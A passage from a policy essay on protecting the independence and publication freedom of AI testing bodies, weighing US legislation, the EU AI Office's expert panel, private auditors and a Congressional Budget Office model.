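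The provisions on publication are weaker than they look. The centre must publish its standards and guidelines, but the director "may" publish any evaluation "as the Director determines appropriate". This makes a named official responsible for deciding what to release, which nobody clearly is today. But a Secretary who disliked the decision could replace the director.

Another clause might give companies a say in what the director publishes, since information a company provides could be made public only with its consent. If a company gives staff access to a model and they find that its safeguards fail, the finding is their own work, but the company could argue that it rests on information the company provided. The bill leaves unclear whether publishing the finding would require consent. Officials also could not use information from a company to regulate it, so a regulator who learned of a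 serious flaw this way would apparently have to establish it again from another source.

Because it would be a statute, that clause would probably also remove whistleblower protection from a researcher who made a suppressed result public.

The bill does more for the centre's influence. Its director would have a place in any White House process on AI policy and could send assessments straight to the National Security Council. The Commerce Secretary would report each year to two congressional committees on the centre's budget, goals and staffing gaps, and on dangerous abilities that AI systems have or may soon have. The director could also keep working with the British institute. The centre would gain no power to compel companies, and it would close after five years unless Congress renewed it, so its leaders would always have to keep renewal in mind.

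The House Science Committee approved the bill 29–0, after adopting a replacement text that it said made technical and conforming changes. It also added duties to develop standards for AI agents and to follow trends in AI systems that do AI research. The bill authorises $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, but Congress would still decide each year how much to provide. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, said he would support more funding, according to Roll Call (2026).

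Obernolte proposed $100 million for CAISI but withdrew his amendment. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that he did so because nobody could yet know the right figure, while Transformer's sources attribute the withdrawal to a House rule that capped the amount. At a July hearing, Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, agreed that the centre needed more money to recruit skilled people for "tours of duty". Short tours would make hiring easier, but they would also bring in people who have just left the companies they test, may soon return to them, and have little time to build up government job protection.

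The draft Great American AI Act, which Obernolte and the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan released in June, was more ambitious. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office, the bill would authorise $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029 and let the centre charge fees to large developers and to the private auditors it would license. The centre would leave NIST but stay in the Commerce Department, and the Secretary would again choose the director.

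That move would remove a layer of management between the centre and a cabinet member, but it would also give the centre a more direct route to him. Transformer reports that some members of Congress have discussed going further and putting the centre in the Energy, War or State Department, because the Commerce Department's mission of promoting growth can conflict with a concern for safety. A cabinet secretary would still be in charge at any of the three. The draft also protects whistleblowers at AI companies from retaliation, but the summary describes no equivalent for the centre's own staff.

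The sponsors split the draft into 11 bills so that each could go to the right committee. None had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), and Obernolte hoped to combine them for a vote in December. A separate Senate bill to write the centre into law has been pending since February, according to MeriTalk. Any of these bills that have not passed when the current Congress ends in early January will lapse. Trahan has been rewriting the part on large developers, the FRONTIER Act, and may advance it without Obernolte, according to Lau and colleagues. H.R. 9363 is more likely to be reintroduced unchanged, because nobody on the committee voted against it.

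### Independent experts beside a regulator

Unlike Britain and the United States, the European Union can compel access to AI models. Under its AI Act of 2024, the AI Office, part of the European Commission, oversees the most capable general-purpose models and has a scientific panel of independent experts attached to it.

The Commission selects the panel's members for their expertise in AI. They must be independent of any company that provides AI systems, publish a declaration of interests, and neither seek nor take instructions from anyone while doing the panel's work. Rules the Commission adopted in March 2025 allow up to 60 members on renewable two-year terms. Members keep their outside careers, so one who annoyed the Commission would lose little by leaving, just as David Nutt lost little when a British home secretary dismissed him.

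The panel advises on testing methods and on which models count as posing a systemic risk. Its strongest power is to send the AI Office a "qualified alert", a reasoned warning that a model poses a concrete and identifiable risk across the EU or meets the conditions for the stricter category. An alert can lead to four further steps:

1. The Commission may demand documents from the developer.
2. If the documents are not enough, or to investigate a systemic risk, it may evaluate the model, and it can appoint panel members to do so.
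3. It may require access to the model, including its source code.
4. If the developer refuses, it may impose a fine of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A developer with sales of €10 billion would risk €300 million by refusing. By contrast, the US centre can only ask again.

The Commission decides whether to take each of those steps. It may read an alert and do nothing, and the Act does not require anyone to publish the alert. The Commission also wants European companies to catch up with American ones, which gives it a reason to treat some developers more leniently than others. The panel's members are personally independent and make their own judgements, but they do not control the release of their findings. Publishing an annual count of alerts, with the Commission's response to each, would let outsiders see whether it was ignoring the panel.

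The design is nearly untested. The Commission's power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models began only on 2 August 2026, and no alert appears to have become public since then. Requiring independence from providers may also exclude many of the people who know these models best, because they have worked for the companies that make them.

### Outside evaluators

If governments can't be trusted to leave testers alone, private testers may seem safer. The draft Great American AI Act and its successor, the FRONTIER Act, would require large developers to hire "independent verification organizations" licensed by the US centre. These auditors would check whether a developer follows its published plan for managing catastrophic risks and whether the plan is good enough.

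Supporters mainly stress flexibility. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) argues that private auditors are more agile than a federal regulator and can use the same technology as the companies they examine. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, likes that the bill licenses assessors and leaves detailed technical standards out of the law, where they would soon become outdated. Private auditors also do not have to please a minister.

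Auditing firms have clients to please. If an auditor has four clients who each pay $5 million a year, a harsh report that drives one away costs the firm a quarter of its income, and every developer will learn which firm wrote it. The draft Act partly addresses this by requiring developers to give auditors sufficient access and letting the centre revoke the licence of a firm that isn't independent. But the developer still chooses and pays the firm. The draft would also protect auditors from claims over losses caused by a model they had audited, which removes one reason to be careful.

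The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes to cut that tie with a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditing firms against minimum standards and assign them to audits. Developers who opt in would fund the system through fees. The memo's opening claim that AI safety now rests "entirely" on tests by companies or vendors they select overlooks the British institute and the US centre. But its diagnosis of the market for paid audits is sound, and good evidence from another industry supports its remedy.

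Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat used to choose and pay the private auditors who measured their pollution. Esther Duflo and three other economists ran a two-year experiment with the state regulator and published the results in 2013. In the experimental group, the regulator assigned auditors to factories at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and other inspectors repeated some of their measurements. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories cut their emissions. The experiment changed the assignment, pay and checking together, so the results can't be credited to random assignment alone. Smoke readings are also easier to check than judgements about how dangerous an AI model is.

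Because the proposed clearinghouse is opt-in, a developer that expects a bad audit can stay out, just as it can decline to sign an agreement with the US centre. A law could make participation compulsory, and somebody would then need to run the clearinghouse. The federation argues that recent Supreme Court decisions, including *Trump v. Slaughter*, will erode neutral oversight by federal agencies, and that Congress should therefore keep the agencies overseeing private auditors. But if the President can dismiss whoever oversees the auditors, he can use accreditation to pressure them.

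One system the memo holds up as a model shows how this happens. An independent board oversees the firms that audit American public companies. Its chair left in July 2025, reportedly because the new head of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which supervises the board, had asked her to resign.

Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, argues that private auditors lack the capacity and security clearances to replace official reviews, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The American AI Security Act, which he and a Republican colleague introduced in November, would make developers give the National Security Agency access to powerful models for 30 days before release, with a possible 30-day extension. Developers would generally have to follow the agency's recommendations to release a model. The bill would solve the problem of access,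 but it would give the work to one of the most secretive agencies in the government.

The US government buys cars from dealers, crashes them and publishes the results, a practice that the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) compares with AI testing. Manufacturers can't refuse access to cars already on sale. A government tester could likewise buy access to a released AI model and publish its findings, but it would need the developer's consent or a law to test a model before release or with the safeguards off.

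### A body that answers to the legislature

Congress faced a similar problem in the early 1970s, when it depended on the President's budget office for figures about the President's budget. In 1974 it created the Congressional Budget Office. The leaders of the two chambers appoint the director on the advice of the budget committees, and the director hires the staff. By law, the leaders and the director must ignore party affiliation when making these choices. The director serves four years, and only a vote of the House or the Senate can end the term early.

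The CBO must estimate the cost of nearly every bill that a full committee approves, and it publishes those estimates online. It makes no policy recommendations. Neither the President nor an individual legislator can hold back a finished estimate, although the office gives committees private, preliminary figures while they draft a bill. The CBO can also demand data from federal agencies.

These rules have survived political pressure. In 2017 the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), led by Republican appointee Keith Hall, estimated that a Republican health bill would leave 23 million more people without insurance within a decade. Some House Republicans tried to abolish the 89-person division that writes the estimates, but the House rejected the proposal 309 to 116. More recently, the CBO's estimate of who pays the 2025 tariffs contradicted the President, who had no power to dismiss its director.

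An AI testing office on this model would have a duty to publish and a head whom the White House couldn't remove. It couldn't order companies to hand over their models, but a congressional committee could subpoena documents or testimony on its behalf. Congress couldn't give the office regulatory powers, such as licensing auditors or blocking a release, because the Supreme Court held in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) that an official whom Congress can remove may not carry out the laws.

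A legislature can also abandon its own experts. The Office of Technology Assessment advised Congress on scientific questions from the 1970s until 1995, when a new Republican majority stopped funding it. The office had many admirers, but Congress did not rely on it for regular work. By contrast, the Congressional Budget Office's estimates are part of the procedure for passing a bill.

### Influence and freedom to publish

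These designs suggest a trade-off between influence and independence. Officials close to a minister or president may be listened to but also have to take orders, while officials at a distance may speak freely but be ignored. Some argue for moving the US centre closer to the White House because it would have more influence there, and some fear that outside auditors will achieve little because they will be ignored.

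The US centre's experience in 2026 only partly fits the first half. According to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, which relays a report in The Information, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited Kratsios and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, to co-manage the centre in about April 2026. In October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official attributed the planned move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Closeness to the White House gave the centre an advocate, since Kratsios later asked Congress for more resources, but it also brought Cairncross's involvement and the reported halt on publishing. The export controls on Anthropic's models suggest that in June officials were directing the centre without listening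 to it.

Britain seems to contradict the trade-off. Transformer judges that its institute has more influence across government than the US centre, though neither has regulatory powers. The British institute works with the National Cyber Security Centre, its chief technology officer is also the prime minister's AI adviser, and its interim director came from GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. Despite this closeness to power, it publishes more than the US centre.

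One explanation is that the institute has much more money, so it can both advise officials and write public reports, while the centre has to choose. Another is that British ministers have had less reason to interfere. Most of the models the institute tests are American, and the US government decides whether to restrict or release them. A finding that embarrasses a company in San Francisco does a British minister little harm, though perhaps more if he is hoping for its investment. Nobody has reported a case in which the institute wanted to publish something its minister wanted kept secret. Until that happens, its freedom to publish shows that its ministers have been tolerant, but it is too early to say whether the arrangement would protect it from one who wasn't.

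The CBO is a better test, since presidents and party leaders have often found its figures unwelcome. It is independent of the White House, and people listen to it mainly because Congress's budget rules rely on its estimates. If a bill's estimated cost exceeds a budget limit, a senator can object, and supporters then usually need 60 votes to continue.

Legislators can still avoid an estimate they dislike. In 2025 Republican senators measured their tax bill against a baseline that assumed expiring tax cuts would continue. The CBO estimated that the bill would cost about $3.4 trillion over ten years by the usual method and save about $0.4 trillion by the senators' method. The senators passed the bill, but the CBO published both figures, so anyone could see how much the new baseline changed the estimate.

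An evaluator's influence therefore seems to depend more on whether somebody has to use its findings than on its distance from government. The EU panel has a mild version of this, because its alerts give the Commission grounds to open an investigation. An American law could go further and require the Commerce Department to publish the centre's assessment with any decision to restrict a model, or to explain in writing why there was no assessment. Officials could still decide against the assessment.

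### Which protections would have stopped the events of 2026

The table sets the year's main events at the US centre against the protection that would have been needed to block each one.

| Event | Protection that would have blocked it | Effect of H.R. 9363 |
|---|---|---|
| White House asks the new director to resign (April) | Appointment by Congress, or a fixed term with removal only for cause | None |
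| Notice of testing agreements disappears from the website (May) | A duty to publish every agreement | None |
| Order on hacking tests leaves the centre off the list of officials to consult (June) | A legal right to take part | Probably would have helped |
| White House reportedly halts public assessments (June) | A duty to publish by a fixed date | Slight, because the director would decide on release |
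| Director Chris Fall resigns (July) | None, since the reason is unknown | None |
| Officials asked to report to the White House (October and November) | A place outside the executive branch | None |

The natural way to protect the director is to allow removal only for cause. *Slaughter* left some room for this protection in bodies that only investigate and inform, so a centre that tests models and publishes results might qualify, especially outside the Commerce Department. H.R. 9363 explicitly denies the centre any power to make or enforce rules, but the draft Great American AI Act would let it license auditors, which looks much more like executive power. Congress may therefore have to choose between a centre that can regulate and one whose director the President can't dismiss at will.

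A duty to publish would have been the most useful protection in June, because it would not have depended on who was director. The law could require the centre to list each test when it begins and to publish a summary within, say, 90 days of the model's release. An official who wanted a delay would have to sign a statement of the reasons and send the full report to the committees in Congress. The President could still have classified the results, but he would have had to explain to legislators who had read both why tests of American models were secret while comparable tests of Chinese models were public.

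A duty to publish has a drawback while testing remains voluntary. Developers may prefer not to be tested if they know a bad report will certainly appear, and the most worrying models would be the most likely to go untested. Compulsory access would solve this, but Gottheimer's bill compels access for an agency that rarely publishes, and H.R. 9363 allows publication without compelling access. A simpler remedy, which needs no regulator or subpoena, is for the federal government, a large customer for AI, to refuse to buy any model whose developer has not let the centre test it and publish the result.
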